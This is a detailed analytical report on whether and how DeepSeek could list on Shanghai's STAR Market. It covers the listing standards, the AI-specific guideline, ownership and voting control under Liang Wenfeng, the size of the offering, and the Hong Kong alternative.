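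The objection to these listings is that ordinary investors have little basis for judging the share price. When a company makes a steady profit, investors can compare its share price with its earnings and those of similar companies. Without a profit, the price depends on forecasts, and under the fifth standard there may be almost no sales to base them on. Heyuan planned to raise 3.5 billion yuan, about 139 times its 2024 revenue. Few ordinary investors can evaluate a clinical trial or an AI model's test results, and earlier investors often know the company better and paid much less for their shares.

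The SSE accepts that these shares are riskier than most, so it keeps out less experienced investors, warns the rest and makes sponsors watch the companies closely. Separate rules limit how soon the main shareholders of an unprofitable company can sell. *培育更多耐心资本 支持企业穿越创新周期* (黄, 2025) cites Zhang Zongxin, a finance professor at Fudan University, as saying that gathering unprofitable companies in one tier would make the risks easier to recognize.

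Signing a risk statement, however, does not help an investor work out what a share is worth. People who could not open a STAR Market account may also still own these shares through a fund, without ever seeing the "U" or signing anything.

The 2025 reform also tried to give investors better evidence of a company's worth. Applicants under the fifth standard can disclose that experienced professional investors have put money into them, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange considers this when judging whether the market values the company. The exchange reasoned that such investors have studied the technology and risked their own money. That is better evidence than a sponsor's forecast, but these investors usually bought earlier at a lower price and may be looking to sell, so their investment does not show that the public should pay more.

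The most effective protection is probably that the authorities have admitted so few loss-making companies. Only about a tenth of the companies on the STAR Market in July 2026 had listed at a loss, which fits the SSE's promise to "keep scrutiny at entrance to the public market". The drawback is that the SSE and the CSRC must decide which loss-making companies deserve a chance, although the registration system was supposed to leave more of that judgment to investors.

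## Would DeepSeek meet the conditions?

DeepSeek easily meets the market-value test. The October funding round valued it at more than 150 times the highest minimum market value in the five listing standards. But its revenue grew so fast in 2026 that the choice of standard depends on which year's accounts the company files.

### Which listing standard could it use?

The revenue tests use the last full financial year with audited accounts. DeepSeek's revenue was roughly 47 million yuan in 2025 and 475 million in the first seven months of 2026, if The Information's sources are right. For a company with one vote per share, the result would be quite different depending on which of the two years is tested.

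| Standard | If 2025 is the last audited year | If 2026 is the last audited year |
|---|---|---|
| First (profit) | No | Very unlikely |
| Second (revenue of 200 million yuan and research spending) | No | Almost certainly |
| Third (revenue of 300 million yuan and operating cash flow) | No | Unknown, because DeepSeek's operating cash flow is not public |
| Fourth (revenue of 300 million yuan) | No | Yes, if the audit confirms the reported sales |
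| Fifth (technical progress) | Yes, if it satisfies Guideline No. 10 | Yes, if it satisfies Guideline No. 10 |

The fourth standard is the simplest for 2026. By July, before raising its prices, DeepSeek had already exceeded the 300 million yuan revenue threshold by 175 million. Under the second standard, a company must also have spent at least 15% of its revenue on research over three years. If DeepSeek's 2026 revenue is 3 billion yuan, it would need about 460 million yuan of research spending over the three years, plus a little to account for 2024 revenue. Its total costs in 2025 alone were about 980 million yuan, and research probably made up most of them.

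DeepSeek could also qualify under the first standard if it made a profit for 2026, but it would have to earn more than 715 million yuan in the last five months of the year to offset its loss in the first seven. Higher sales help, but depreciation on new equipment and the share options it set aside in June reduce profit. Accounting rules treat options as pay and spread their value over the years an employee must stay to earn them. If the options were worth the full 17.5 billion yuan and employees earned them over four years, they would add about 4.4 billion yuan a year to costs. The actual figure depends on what employees must pay for the shares, which DeepSeek has not disclosed.

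DeepSeek could file in early 2027 with 2025 still as its last full audited year. Under the CSRC's *首次公开发行股票注册管理办法* (2023), the registration rules for all mainland IPOs, a prospectus can use accounts for six months after their end date, or up to nine in special cases. Accounts to 30 September 2026 could therefore be used until 31 March 2027, which fits the timetable in the early press reports. With 2025 as its last full year, DeepSeek could apply only under the fifth standard.

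The SSE would then need updated accounts during the review, which would include 2026. A company can change its standard before the listing committee meets if new accounts mean it no longer meets the one it chose, according to the SSE's *上海证券交易所科创板股票发行上市审核问答* (2019), a set of answers for applicants. Higher revenue would not disqualify DeepSeek from the fifth standard, so it might have no grounds to switch. It therefore has to decide before applying whether to file early under the fifth standard or wait a few months for the fourth.

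Waiting has an advantage because an auditor can confirm revenue, whereas technical progress is a matter of judgment. Guideline No. 10 applies only to companies that use the fifth standard, which its first article describes as companies that have not yet reached a certain scale of revenue. 钛媒体's July commentary called the guideline practically tailor-made for DeepSeek. That was reasonable when DeepSeek's latest full-year revenue was 47 million yuan, but it may not need the guideline by the time it applies.

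### What does Guideline No. 10 ask for?

*SSE Issues the Fifth Listing Standard of the STAR Market for AI* (2026), an English summary on the legal database LexisNexis China, groups the main requirements of the 15-article guideline under technical advantage, results so far, state approvals and market potential. None of these requirements is numerical. The company has to argue in its prospectus that it meets them, and the sponsor has to check the evidence and give an explicit opinion on it. The SSE therefore has wide discretion, which is an advantage for well-known companies.

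**Line of business (article 3).** The company's main business must be developing its own large models, providing model services, or building applications on large models, and it must be in a field that national AI policy supports. DeepSeek does the first two. The SSE's filing rules of April 2024 already list AI among the industries eligible for the STAR Market.

**Technical lead (article 4).** An applicant must have a clear technical advantage and major research results, or be leading a key national AI project. The Shanghai Stock Exchange expects evidence on algorithms, model size, performance, robustness and safety. It also expects evidence on progress with agents and with models that handle images or sound as well as text, and on how the company obtains and manages its data. The company must also report its rankings over the past year in the main Chinese and international model evaluations.

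DeepSeek has a strong record of invention. It publishes its methods in detail, and in September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model. The ranking requirement is harder to meet because it covers only the past year. R1 came out in January 2025, so an application in 2027 would have to rely on the V4 models and their successors, and a new release from a competitor can change the rankings within weeks.

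Safety is a weak point. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 had complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A rival government ran the test, and DeepSeek has since replaced the model. But the guideline lists safety as a measure of technical quality, so the SSE's reviewers could ask about it.

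**A model in large-scale use (article 5).** At least one model must be on the market and in wide use when the company applies. The company can show this with user numbers, recent calls to the model, download rankings on the main AI sites and examples of use in real businesses. The China Securities Journal said that a launch followed by wide use is strong proof that a model has a workable business behind it.

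This is probably the easiest condition for DeepSeek to meet. Its chat app topped Apple's US download chart in January 2025, and by that September users had downloaded R1 nearly 11 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. DeepSeek releases its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so other companies can run the models on their own servers. DeepSeek earns nothing from most of that use and cannot fully measure it. The guideline includes download rankings, so DeepSeek gets some credit for use that brings in no revenue.

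**State approvals (articles 5 and 6).** The company must have completed the assessments and filings that the law requires for its models. In China, the operator of a public chatbot that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the internet regulator. DeepSeek has run such a service openly for years, so it has presumably completed the basic filings. Its lawyers would still have to check every later model and service. DeepSeek added telecommunications services to its permitted business in November 2026, possibly to bring its approvals up to date, although the register doesn't include a reason.

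**Standing and market (articles 7 and 8).** An applicant must rank near the top of its industry, hold an important place in the supply chain and be recognized by other companies. It also needs a large market and a competitive edge in it. DeepSeek can point to Tencent's investment and to the rivals, including Tencent, that have built its models into their products. 中财网's *DeepSeek据报备战科创板IPO 相关参股公司有望受益* (2026) quotes a CITIC Securities research note that describes DeepSeek as leading the domestic AI industry, but this is weak evidence because CITIC has a stake in DeepSeek and hopes to earn fees from the IPO. The guideline does not reserve the top position for one company, so rivals such as Zhipu and MiniMax, which have also announced plans for mainland listings, could qualify too.

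Article 9 requires DeepSeek to have definite arrangements for making money from its models, and no obvious shortfall in commercial prospects that could seriously threaten its ability to stay in business. DeepSeek's history counts against it here. For most of its existence it kept to the principles of "no fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization", according to NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). As late as July 2026, its managers were telling potential investors that it would stay focused on frontier research rather than short-term commercial projects.

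The company had nonetheless begun to act commercially. Its sales were growing quickly, even after a large price increase, and it had enough cash to address concerns about whether it could stay in business. The guideline asks for a plan and does not require a profit. DeepSeek should be able to write one, but the prospectus would have to explain what the free app is for, how the company makes money when competitors can host the same models, and how much revenue it expects from the equipment it is buying. Liang has so far avoided making such commitments in public.

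Under article 10, models must comply with Chinese law on national security, data, privacy, intellectual property, online content and fair competition. A company with business abroad must also follow the rules on exporting technology and moving data across borders.

DeepSeek has users and API customers in many countries. Italy's data protection authority blocked its app in January 2025, and in April 2025 South Korea's found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data abroad without their consent. Those decisions applied foreign law, so they do not show that DeepSeek broke the Chinese rules the SSE would look at first, but investors would want to know about them. China also restricts the export of some AI technologies, while DeepSeek lets anyone in the world download its weights. The authorities have allowed this since 2023 and have praised Chinese open models, so they are unlikely to object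 now, but the sponsor would still want a legal opinion.

Questions about intellectual property could take longer to resolve. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation. A reviewer in Shanghai might give little weight to an American competitor's complaint, but DeepSeek would have to describe where its training data came from, and the sponsor would share liability if the description were false.

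Overall, DeepSeek would probably satisfy the guideline. Few Chinese developers could make a better case on technology and use. Its commercial plan is weak mainly in comparison with that of a company already organized around selling its models, which seems to be the kind of company the guideline was written for.

### Is DeepSeek old enough?

Whichever standard it chooses, DeepSeek must also meet the conditions in the CSRC's registration rules, which include being a joint-stock company that has operated continuously for at least three years. DeepSeek was founded on 17 July 2023, according to *Deepseek技术全景解析* (2025), an overview of the company by the consultancy 智研咨询. It turned three on 17 July 2026, the same week the press first reported the listing plan. The timing may be a coincidence, but an application before then would have failed for this reason alone.

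DeepSeek was apparently still an ordinary limited company in late November 2026. Converting to a joint-stock company would not restart the three-year period if DeepSeek turned its net assets into shares at book value. This is the value recorded in its accounts, which can be far below what investors think the company is worth. If DeepSeek revalued its assets upward, the three years would restart and it could not apply until about 2030.

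The rules also require auditors to give a clean opinion on the last three years' accounts. DeepSeek's 2023 accounts cover less than six months. If it waits for the 2026 audit, it can present three complete years, which is another reason not to file early. The auditors must also be satisfied with its internal financial controls, so a finance chief who arrived only in late 2026 would have little time to prepare.

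### Have too many researchers left?

A STAR Market applicant must show that its main business, directors, senior managers and core technical staff have been stable, with no major adverse change, for the past two years. The same person must also have controlled the company throughout that time. DeepSeek has always developed models, and Liang has controlled it continuously, but its researchers make the condition on core technical staff harder to meet.

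The SSE's 2019 explanation of how it judges staff changes is still a useful guide, because the draft registration rules largely carry over the STAR Market's original conditions, according to the CSRC's note on them (2023). The company decides who counts as core technical staff and gives its reasons. The group usually includes the heads of technology and research, the main members of the research department and the main inventors. The SSE then considers what share of the directors, managers and core staff have left, and whether their departure has seriously harmed the business. If the replacements came from within the company, the SSE does not normally treat the change as adverse.

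In February 2025, before most of the departures, 赛迪研究院's *deepseek大模型生态报告* (2025), from a research institute under China's industry ministry, profiled Liang and six other members of DeepSeek's team. Two of those six, Luo Fuli and Wang Bingxuan, have since gone to competitors. This gives only a rough idea of the losses, as the list did not include Guo Daya, the R1 researcher who joined ByteDance.

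The institute chose those six names and DeepSeek would choose its own, so two departures out of six may overstate the problem. DeepSeek could not simply name people who had stayed, because reviewers can compare its choice with the author lists on its papers. It has a better argument that the work continued, since few of V4's authors had left and it released the model after losing Guo. More departures before the application would weaken this argument, so Liang has a regulatory reason as well as a commercial one to keep researchers.

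### Is it independent of High-Flyer?

Liang controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, which used to fund it. The rules allow a founder to control other businesses, but the applicant must have its own assets, staff, finances and management. Its dealings with the founder's other companies must not be clearly unfair or seriously compromise its independence.

Competition between DeepSeek and High-Flyer should not be an obstacle. Under the SSE's 2019 guidance, competition is normally a problem if the founder's other company earns at least 30% as much as the applicant does from the same kind of business. High-Flyer manages investments. Its two fund management firms each manage more than 10 billion yuan, according to 智研咨询, and nothing suggests that either sells access to AI models.

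DeepSeek's shared history with High-Flyer would take more work to explain. Before DeepSeek existed, High-Flyer built two computing clusters, the second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and DeepSeek used High-Flyer's machines for its early models. In a prospectus, DeepSeek would have to disclose who now owns the equipment, software and patents, what it paid to use them, and whether High-Flyer's money came as capital or as loans.

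The price affects DeepSeek's accounts. Suppose that in 2025 High-Flyer gave DeepSeek free use of computers that would have cost 300 million yuan to rent elsewhere. DeepSeek's reported loss for that year would be 935 million yuan, but it would have lost 1,235 million as an independent company. The SSE would want the dealings to be fairly priced and to know whether they were continuing.

Staff also link DeepSeek to High-Flyer. A company's prospectus has to show that its senior managers hold no position at the founder's other companies except on the board. If Liang becomes DeepSeek's general manager, he will have to give up any management post at High-Flyer. DeepSeek also needs to sort out its investments. 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, through its own funds, put about 175 million yuan into shares in CXMT's offering and 141 million into that of the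 robot maker Unitree. Buying new shares is routine for a hedge fund but unusual for a model developer, so a reviewer might well ask who managed DeepSeek's funds and whose money they held.

The private rounds have made the conditions easier to meet, because DeepSeek no longer depends on High-Flyer to pay its bills. The remaining issues mostly concern documents and prices, which due diligence and tutoring are meant to resolve.

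However, the rounds complicated DeepSeek's ownership, and the rules require clear ownership of the shares held by the founder and by any vehicle the founder controls. Most outside investors hold their stakes through partnerships that Liang manages, and some have resold their allocations through further layers. The luggage maker Kairun, for example, traced a 0.0114% interest in DeepSeek through one partnership. Before a company applies, the CSRC requires it to end any arrangement in which one person secretly holds shares for another. With so many layers, finding every such arrangement could take CITIC longer than checking the accounts.

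### How much would it have to sell?

The STAR Market's listing rules normally require a company to offer the public at least 25% of its post-IPO shares, or at least 10% if its share capital exceeds 400 million yuan. Share capital is the total face value of the shares, usually one yuan each, not their market value. DeepSeek can set its share capital at any amount up to the value of its net assets when it becomes a joint-stock company, so it should easily qualify for the 10% minimum.

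The 10% rule was still in force at the end of 2025. 上海证券交易所 (2025) described that April's revision of the listing rules as a corporate governance update following a change in the Company Law. In December, the AI chip designer MetaX sold 10.02% of its enlarged share capital on the STAR Market and ended up with 400.1 million shares, just enough to qualify for the lower minimum. Guideline No. 10 makes no exception for AI companies, which article 13 holds to the ordinary listing conditions.

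Selling a tenth of DeepSeek would be a very large offering. If investors value the company at 500 billion yuan before the sale, roughly the starting valuation of its second private round, the existing shares must make up 90% of the enlarged company. The enlarged company is then worth 500 ÷ 0.9, or about 555.6 billion yuan, and the new shares must raise about 55.6 billion. But the money raised in the second round has since added to the company's value. Starting from 615.5 billion yuan, the same calculation gives about 68.4 billion, or roughly $10 billion. At the 25% minimum, the offering would have to raise about 205 billion yuan.

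Before 2026, the largest IPO in mainland China was Agricultural Bank of China's, which raised about 68.5 billion yuan in Shanghai in 2010. DeepSeek would have to raise about as much to meet the 10% minimum, whether or not it could spend the money soon. Liang can raise less only by accepting a lower valuation.

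## How would Liang Wenfeng keep control after a listing?

DeepSeek would have to sell at least a tenth of its enlarged share capital, but this would hardly affect Liang's control, because he already controls almost all of the votes. When DeepSeek bought shares in Unitree's offering in August 2026, it said in a statement that Unitree published that Liang controlled 99.7% of DeepSeek. He held 31.0% directly and controlled the other 68.7% through two partnerships.

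Liang's share of the votes is larger than his share of the company. IT之家 put his direct and indirect ownership at about 67.4% after the October funding round. Most of the rest belongs to investors who hold their stakes through partnerships he runs, and he votes their shares as well as his own.

### The April capital increase

Until April 2026, Liang directly held only 1% of DeepSeek. The other 99% belonged to Ningbo Cheng'en, a limited partnership he controlled. That month DeepSeek raised its registered capital, the total used to calculate each owner's share, from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang took up the whole increase, which raised his direct stake to 34%.

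DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* explains why he might have chosen that figure. Under China's Company Law, a company needs two-thirds of the votes to change its articles of association, alter its capital, merge or dissolve, so anyone with more than a third can block these decisions.

Liang could already block anything through Ningbo Cheng'en. The April increase in his direct stake gave him a veto that did not depend on a partnership agreement or on other partners. He soon lost it, as two funding rounds reduced that stake to 31.0% and then 25.6%, and he now also needs Ningbo Cheng'en's votes to block a major decision.

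Press accounts still repeat an ownership figure that fits the register only before the increase. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*, a June commentary, says that Liang owned 84.29% of DeepSeek after the April change. If he owned that share of the original 10 million yuan of capital and then added 5 million, he would own 67.4% of the present 19.9 million, which is IT之家's figure.

### The June round

DeepSeek's first outside investors put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang, received no votes in DeepSeek and agreed not to sell for five years, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Tencent supplied about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

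*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) lists more terms from the same report. Investors would receive financial information early and have priority in later funding rounds. People close to Liang said he wanted the five-year lock-up to deter anyone hoping for a quick sale. His team also asked every fund to identify the people and companies behind it.

The state-backed National AI Industry Investment Fund was the exception. It invested about 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, kept its votes and was exempt from the five-year lock-up. It received only 0.28% of the company, too little for its votes to change any decision.

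Liang was the largest contributor, with about 20 billion yuan of the 51 billion raised. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, cite a source as saying that leading the round would ensure he still steered the company. But the money seems to have mattered less for his votes than this implies, because the register records no new capital for Liang. It does record new capital for the investors' partnership and the state fund, which together received 8.8% of DeepSeek for about 31 billion yuan. Liang's 20 billion may have paid for the shares he took up in April, or he may have contributed it without taking new shares.

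If outsiders had supplied the whole 51 billion at the same price, they would have owned about 13.7% of DeepSeek, but they would still have had no votes as long as they invested through the partnership. Liang's own investment reduced the share he had to give away, but he kept control through the partnership.

### The October round

The second round was twice as large but followed the same design. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* put it at nearly $16 billion, while earlier reports of $15 billion had rounded the total down to about 100 billion yuan. Tencent and CATL each contributed about 10 billion yuan. State-owned investors, including China Mobile and China Life, supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to 智东西.

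*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郭, 2026) reports that these investors have no votes in DeepSeek either. They invested through a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, while the state AI fund again invested directly.

Investors had little room to bargain. Some tried to get better terms through the fund managers they were investing with, but a person familiar with the round told Yang that almost every request was turned down because the terms were not negotiable. Participants also received relatively little information about DeepSeek. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from this kind of structure.

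The register entry of 17 November shows the result:

| Shareholder | Stake | Who decides how the shares vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng, in his own name | 25.6% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (October investors) | 17.3% | Liang, through the manager |
| Hangzhou Chengli (June investors) | 7.0% | Liang, through the manager |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.4% | The fund |

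### How the partnerships separate money from votes

The general partner of a Chinese limited partnership runs it and is liable for all its debts. The limited partners can lose only what they put in, and in return they may not manage the partnership. When the partnership owns shares in a company, the general partner votes all of those shares.

Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, a small company that is the general partner of both investor partnerships. Acting through a company rather than in person also shields him from the partnerships' debts.

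The general partner needs to put very little money into the partnership. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Hangzhou Chengyan had registered capital of only 6,000 yuan before the October investors joined, 83.33% of it from Hangzhou Chengce. The new money raised the total to about 3.44 billion yuan and cut Chengce's share to 0.0001%. Liang also stopped being a direct partner. But Chengce remained the manager, so it controls the votes on a stake worth about 106 billion yuan with a contribution of about 5,000 yuan.

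This control depends on Chengce remaining the manager of the partnerships. By law, a limited partnership's agreement must state when and how the partners can replace its manager. DeepSeek has not published these agreements. A prospectus would have to explain them, because they determine whether Liang's control of almost a quarter of the shares is secure.

The arrangement also affects when investors can sell. The June investors' five-year lock-up runs until 2031. 虎嗅 points out that the CSRC also requires anyone who acquires shares in the 12 months before an application to hold them for 36 months. If DeepSeek applies by June 2027, this rule will cover both rounds, including the state fund's shares. Under that rule, the October investors could sell in 2029.

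The October investors may have to wait longer to cash out. The STAR Market's rules bar a company's controller from selling shares, whether held directly or indirectly, for three years after listing. Since Liang controls the partnerships, the SSE would probably apply this rule to their shares too. If so, a listing in 2027 would lock the investors in until 2030.

### What the STAR Market allows

Liang could add weighted voting rights, which would give each of his shares more votes than other people's. The STAR Market has allowed this since it opened, a year after Hong Kong began to, but the SSE's listing rules set conditions.

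A company with special voting shares must have an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan, or at least 5 billion with revenue of 500 million in the latest year. This test replaces the five listing standards for ordinary companies. DeepSeek would pass on market value alone, and Guideline No. 10 would not formally apply because it covers only the fifth standard. Special shares could therefore make an early application easier even if Liang did not need the votes. The SSE could still ask for much the same evidence about DeepSeek's technology and business.

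Shareholders must approve special voting shares before the IPO, with two-thirds of the votes cast at a general meeting. After listing, a company without these shares cannot introduce them, and a company that has them can issue more only when it gives every shareholder new shares in proportion to their holdings.

Only a director who has made a major contribution to the company, or an entity that director controls, may hold special shares. The holder must have an interest in at least 10% of the company's voting shares. Each special share can carry up to ten times the votes of an ordinary share, and all special shares must carry the same number of votes. Ordinary shares must carry at least 10% of the total votes.

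On some matters every share has one vote:

- changes to the articles of association, including the number of votes per special share;
- the appointment and dismissal of independent directors;
- the choice of the accounting firm that audits the annual report;
- a merger, division or dissolution of the company, or a change in its legal form.

The Company Law adds the election of audit committee members.

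The extra votes end if the holder leaves the board, dies, becomes unable to do the job or falls below the 10% minimum. They also end if the holder transfers the shares, lets someone else cast the votes or loses control of the vehicle that owns the shares. In each case the affected shares become ordinary shares. If control of the company changes, all special shares become ordinary shares.

UCloud, a cloud computing company in Shanghai, was the first to list under these rules, in January 2020. Its three founders together owned 26.8% of the shares. In March 2019 the shareholders gave each of the founders' shares five votes, which raised the founders' voting power to 64.7%. After the IPO they had 23.1% of the shares and 60.1% of the votes, but still only 23.1% of the votes on a merger or a change to the articles.

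UCloud's founders needed special shares because outside investors owned most of the company and could vote. But nearly all of Liang's investors gave up their votes when they invested.

### A worked example

If DeepSeek converted into a joint-stock company with 900 million shares and sold 100 million new ones, the public would own 10%. The existing owners would hold the original 900 million in their current proportions. Liang would have 230.4 million shares in his own name, Ningbo Cheng'en 447.3 million, the two investor partnerships together 218.7 million, and the state fund 3.5 million.

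If every share has one vote, Liang's own shares give him 23.0% of the votes after the sale. Ningbo Cheng'en's shares bring his total to 67.8%, and the investor partnerships' shares bring it to 89.6%.

If the shares in Liang's own name carried ten votes each, they would have 2,304 million votes. The other 769.6 million shares would have one vote each, making a total of about 3,074 million. Liang's own shares would give him 75.0% of the votes.

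| Shares voting with Liang | One vote each, before the sale | One vote each, after | Ten votes on his own shares, before | Ten votes on his own shares, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own shares only | 25.6% | 23.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| His own and Ningbo Cheng'en's | 75.3% | 67.8% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| His own, Ningbo Cheng'en's and both investor partnerships' | 99.6% | 89.6% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

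He could not also give ten votes to each of Ningbo Cheng'en's shares, because ordinary shares would then have only about 4.5% of the votes, less than half the required minimum. If both holdings carried extra votes, each of their shares could have at most a little over four votes.

### Does he need special shares?

Even with one vote per share, Liang would control 89.6% of the votes at the IPO, enough to win any ordinary decision and any that requires a two-thirds majority.

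Liang would keep control even after the investor partnerships sell their shares. Once the lock-ups expire, the investors will want to sell, and their votes will pass to the buyers. If both partnerships sold everything, Liang would still have 67.8% of the votes, just over two-thirds, through his own shares and Ningbo Cheng'en. Other people, presumably colleagues, own part of Ningbo Cheng'en. Even if they took their shares out and voted against him, he would have about 60.7%.

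He is also unlikely to lose control by selling his own shares. If DeepSeek is unprofitable when it lists and remains so, the STAR Market's rules bar its controller from selling any pre-listing shares for three full financial years. In the fourth and fifth years, the controller may sell up to 2% of the company a year.

Further share issues could eventually weaken Liang's control. After the investor partnerships had sold their entire stakes, DeepSeek would have to issue about 356 million more shares before Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en fell to half of the votes. If the IPO valued the existing company at 615.5 billion yuan, those shares would raise about 243 billion yuan at the IPO price, far more than the two private rounds combined.

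If the share price fell to a quarter of the IPO price, the same 356 million shares would raise only about 61 billion yuan, roughly three years of infrastructure spending at DeepSeek's early 2026 pace. Zhipu's shares fell more than 75% from their peak in four months. If DeepSeek had issued 400 million more shares in total, Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en would have 48.4% of the votes if every share carried one vote, or 79.2% if Liang's own shares carried ten votes each.

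Shares with extra votes would protect Liang's control if DeepSeek had to raise a lot of money at a low price several years after listing. He can adopt them only before the IPO, while he does not need them, and he controls enough votes to do so without anyone else's support.

Special shares would mainly help Liang elect ordinary directors and win votes on business matters. They have only one vote each on mergers and changes to the articles of association, so they would not restore his two-thirds majority on those decisions. They would also give the SSE's reviewers another unusual arrangement to question, in a company whose ownership already needs a long explanation.

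As of 5 December 2026, no public report said that DeepSeek had adopted special shares or planned to. The company filed its articles of association in November, but the press coverage did not describe their voting terms. An ordinary limited company may distribute votes differently from capital, so the articles could already do this. If they do, DeepSeek would have to bring those terms into line with the STAR Market's rules when it converts into a joint-stock company.

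The ownership figures alone give Liang little reason to use special shares. The easier listing test is perhaps a better reason than voting power, but only if DeepSeek wants to apply before it has audited accounts for 2026.

### Objections to the arrangement

Investors who supplied more than 130 billion yuan cannot vote to replace Liang or change his plans. According to a July commentary on 虎嗅, the danger may come when the five-year lock-up expires. Investors could sell just as employees become free to exercise their options, and researchers might leave if the share price fell. Votes would not prevent this, but investors with some influence might press the company to prepare for it earlier.

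The private investors at least knew what they were accepting. They are large companies and professional funds that competed to invest. People who buy in an IPO would have votes, but too few to outvote Liang on most matters.

Public shareholders would have more say over deals between DeepSeek and Liang's other businesses. The STAR Market's rules require shareholders to approve large deals of this kind, and any shareholder with an interest in the deal must abstain. If DeepSeek wanted to buy computers from High-Flyer for several billion yuan, Liang and the partnerships he controls could not vote on the purchase. In the worked example, the public would have 100 million of the 103.5 million shares still voting. The rule protects public shareholders against deals that enrich Liang at their expense, but not against poor decisions about research or spending.

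Some investors resold their stakes through layers of vehicles, and these layers are a more immediate problem for the listing. 黄 reports that some vehicles charge an entry fee and also take up to 40% of later gains. Suppose a buyer pays 100 yuan to a vehicle that charges 15% upfront and 40% of gains. The vehicle invests 85 yuan. If that stake doubles to 170 yuan, the vehicle keeps 34 of the 85 yuan gained, and the buyer ends up with 136 yuan, a 36% return.

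Buyers who pay such fees may be disappointed, but reviewers care more about who the buyers are. The CSRC's 2021 guidance on shareholder disclosure requires a company and its sponsor to check that nobody barred from owning the shares holds them through another entity. If a shell company or partnership with two or more layers of ownership bought shares at a clearly abnormal price, the sponsor must trace every layer to the final owner. The authorities also look for former CSRC staff who used their connections to get pre-IPO shares.

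The number of owners also matters, because a company that sells shares to more than 200 people without the CSRC's approval has made an illegal public offering. Reviewers generally count a properly regulated fund as one holder, but they count each investor in a vehicle that exists only to own the company's shares. Eleven such vehicles with 20 investors each would exceed the limit. The register names only 31 outside investors in the October partnership, but it is hard to tell from that how many people are behind them.

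Some of these layers are easy to trace because listed companies have to disclose large investments. 杨 found that a 7.5 billion yuan fund run by Monolith, a Chinese venture capital firm, had money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. DeepSeek's own terms created some of the layers. Several industrial companies had to join a professional investor's fund, which then entered Liang's partnership.

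Liang seems to have recognised the problem before the application. According to 黄, the Financial Times reported that he had begun to vet some of the final investors personally. 虎嗅 reports that in the October round, DeepSeek turned away at least one investor who tried to enter through a special vehicle, after tracing the money layer by layer. 杨 reports that one backer whom several fund managers wanted also failed DeepSeek's checks. This screening should help with the October investors, but it cannot undo a resale made without DeepSeek's knowledge. The sponsor would have to find any such resales and have the owners unwind them.

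### Does control protect long-term research?

Liang defends the arrangement by arguing that DeepSeek exists to do research that may take years to produce results. Before the June round closed, he told investors that the company wanted to work only on things that would make its models more intelligent, according to one of Jiang and Chen's sources. His stated aim is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities. Shareholders with votes might reasonably prefer advertising in the free app or a smaller research budget.

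DeepSeek's history gives this argument some support. 陈 reports that many people in China's AI industry credit R1 partly to the absence of outside investors, because DeepSeek did not have to hurry to make money. DoNews says High-Flyer's profits made this independence possible. Without those profits, Liang could not have ignored the market, however many votes he had.

That support is weaker now, because the money for the next models comes mostly from investors who expect a return. Liang's votes can stop them from dismissing him, but they can still refuse to buy more shares if they lose confidence in him. After a listing, any such loss of confidence would show in the daily share price.

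The case for control also depends on Liang continuing to choose the right research. R1 is good evidence of his judgement, but it is one success by a small laboratory that spent far less than DeepSeek does today. If he backed the wrong approach with 100 billion yuan, no group of shareholders could outvote him in time to change course.

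## What would Hong Kong have offered instead?

Hong Kong was the most realistic alternative to Shanghai. Two of DeepSeek's main Chinese competitors, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, went public there on January 8 and 9, 2026, respectively. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, filed there confidentially in early September, a few days before Reuters reported DeepSeek's Shanghai plan.

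Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong five months before Guideline No. 10 set out how Shanghai would judge a model developer. Z.ai had registered for pre-IPO tutoring on the mainland in April 2025 but listed in Hong Kong instead. DeepSeek had a clearer route into Shanghai than they did, so their choice is weak evidence that Hong Kong was the natural place for DeepSeek to list.

### Hong Kong's listing rules

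An unprofitable company can list on Hong Kong's main board if it has an expected market value of at least HK$4 billion and revenue of at least HK$500 million (about 430 million yuan) in its latest audited year. DeepSeek had passed that revenue figure by July 2026, so it should qualify once it has audited accounts for the year.

Companies with less revenue can use Chapter 18C of the listing rules, which the Hong Kong exchange added in March 2023 for "specialist technology" companies, including AI developers. A company with revenue of at least HK$250 million counts as commercial and needs a market value of at least HK$4 billion. One with less revenue needs a market value of at least HK$8 billion, heavy research spending and enough cash to cover 125% of its costs for the next year. Both market value minimums have been temporarily lowered until August 2027. DeepSeek's valuation of about HK$720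 billion far exceeds both.

DeepSeek would have more trouble with Chapter 18C's condition on prior investment. In its guidance, the exchange expects at least two experienced, independent investors to have put substantial money into the company at least a year before it applies. DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, so it would normally have to wait until June 2027. The ordinary revenue route does not have this condition, but both routes require three financial years of operating history, which DeepSeek completes only at the end of 2026. Hong Kong was therefore unlikely to be much quicker than Shanghai.

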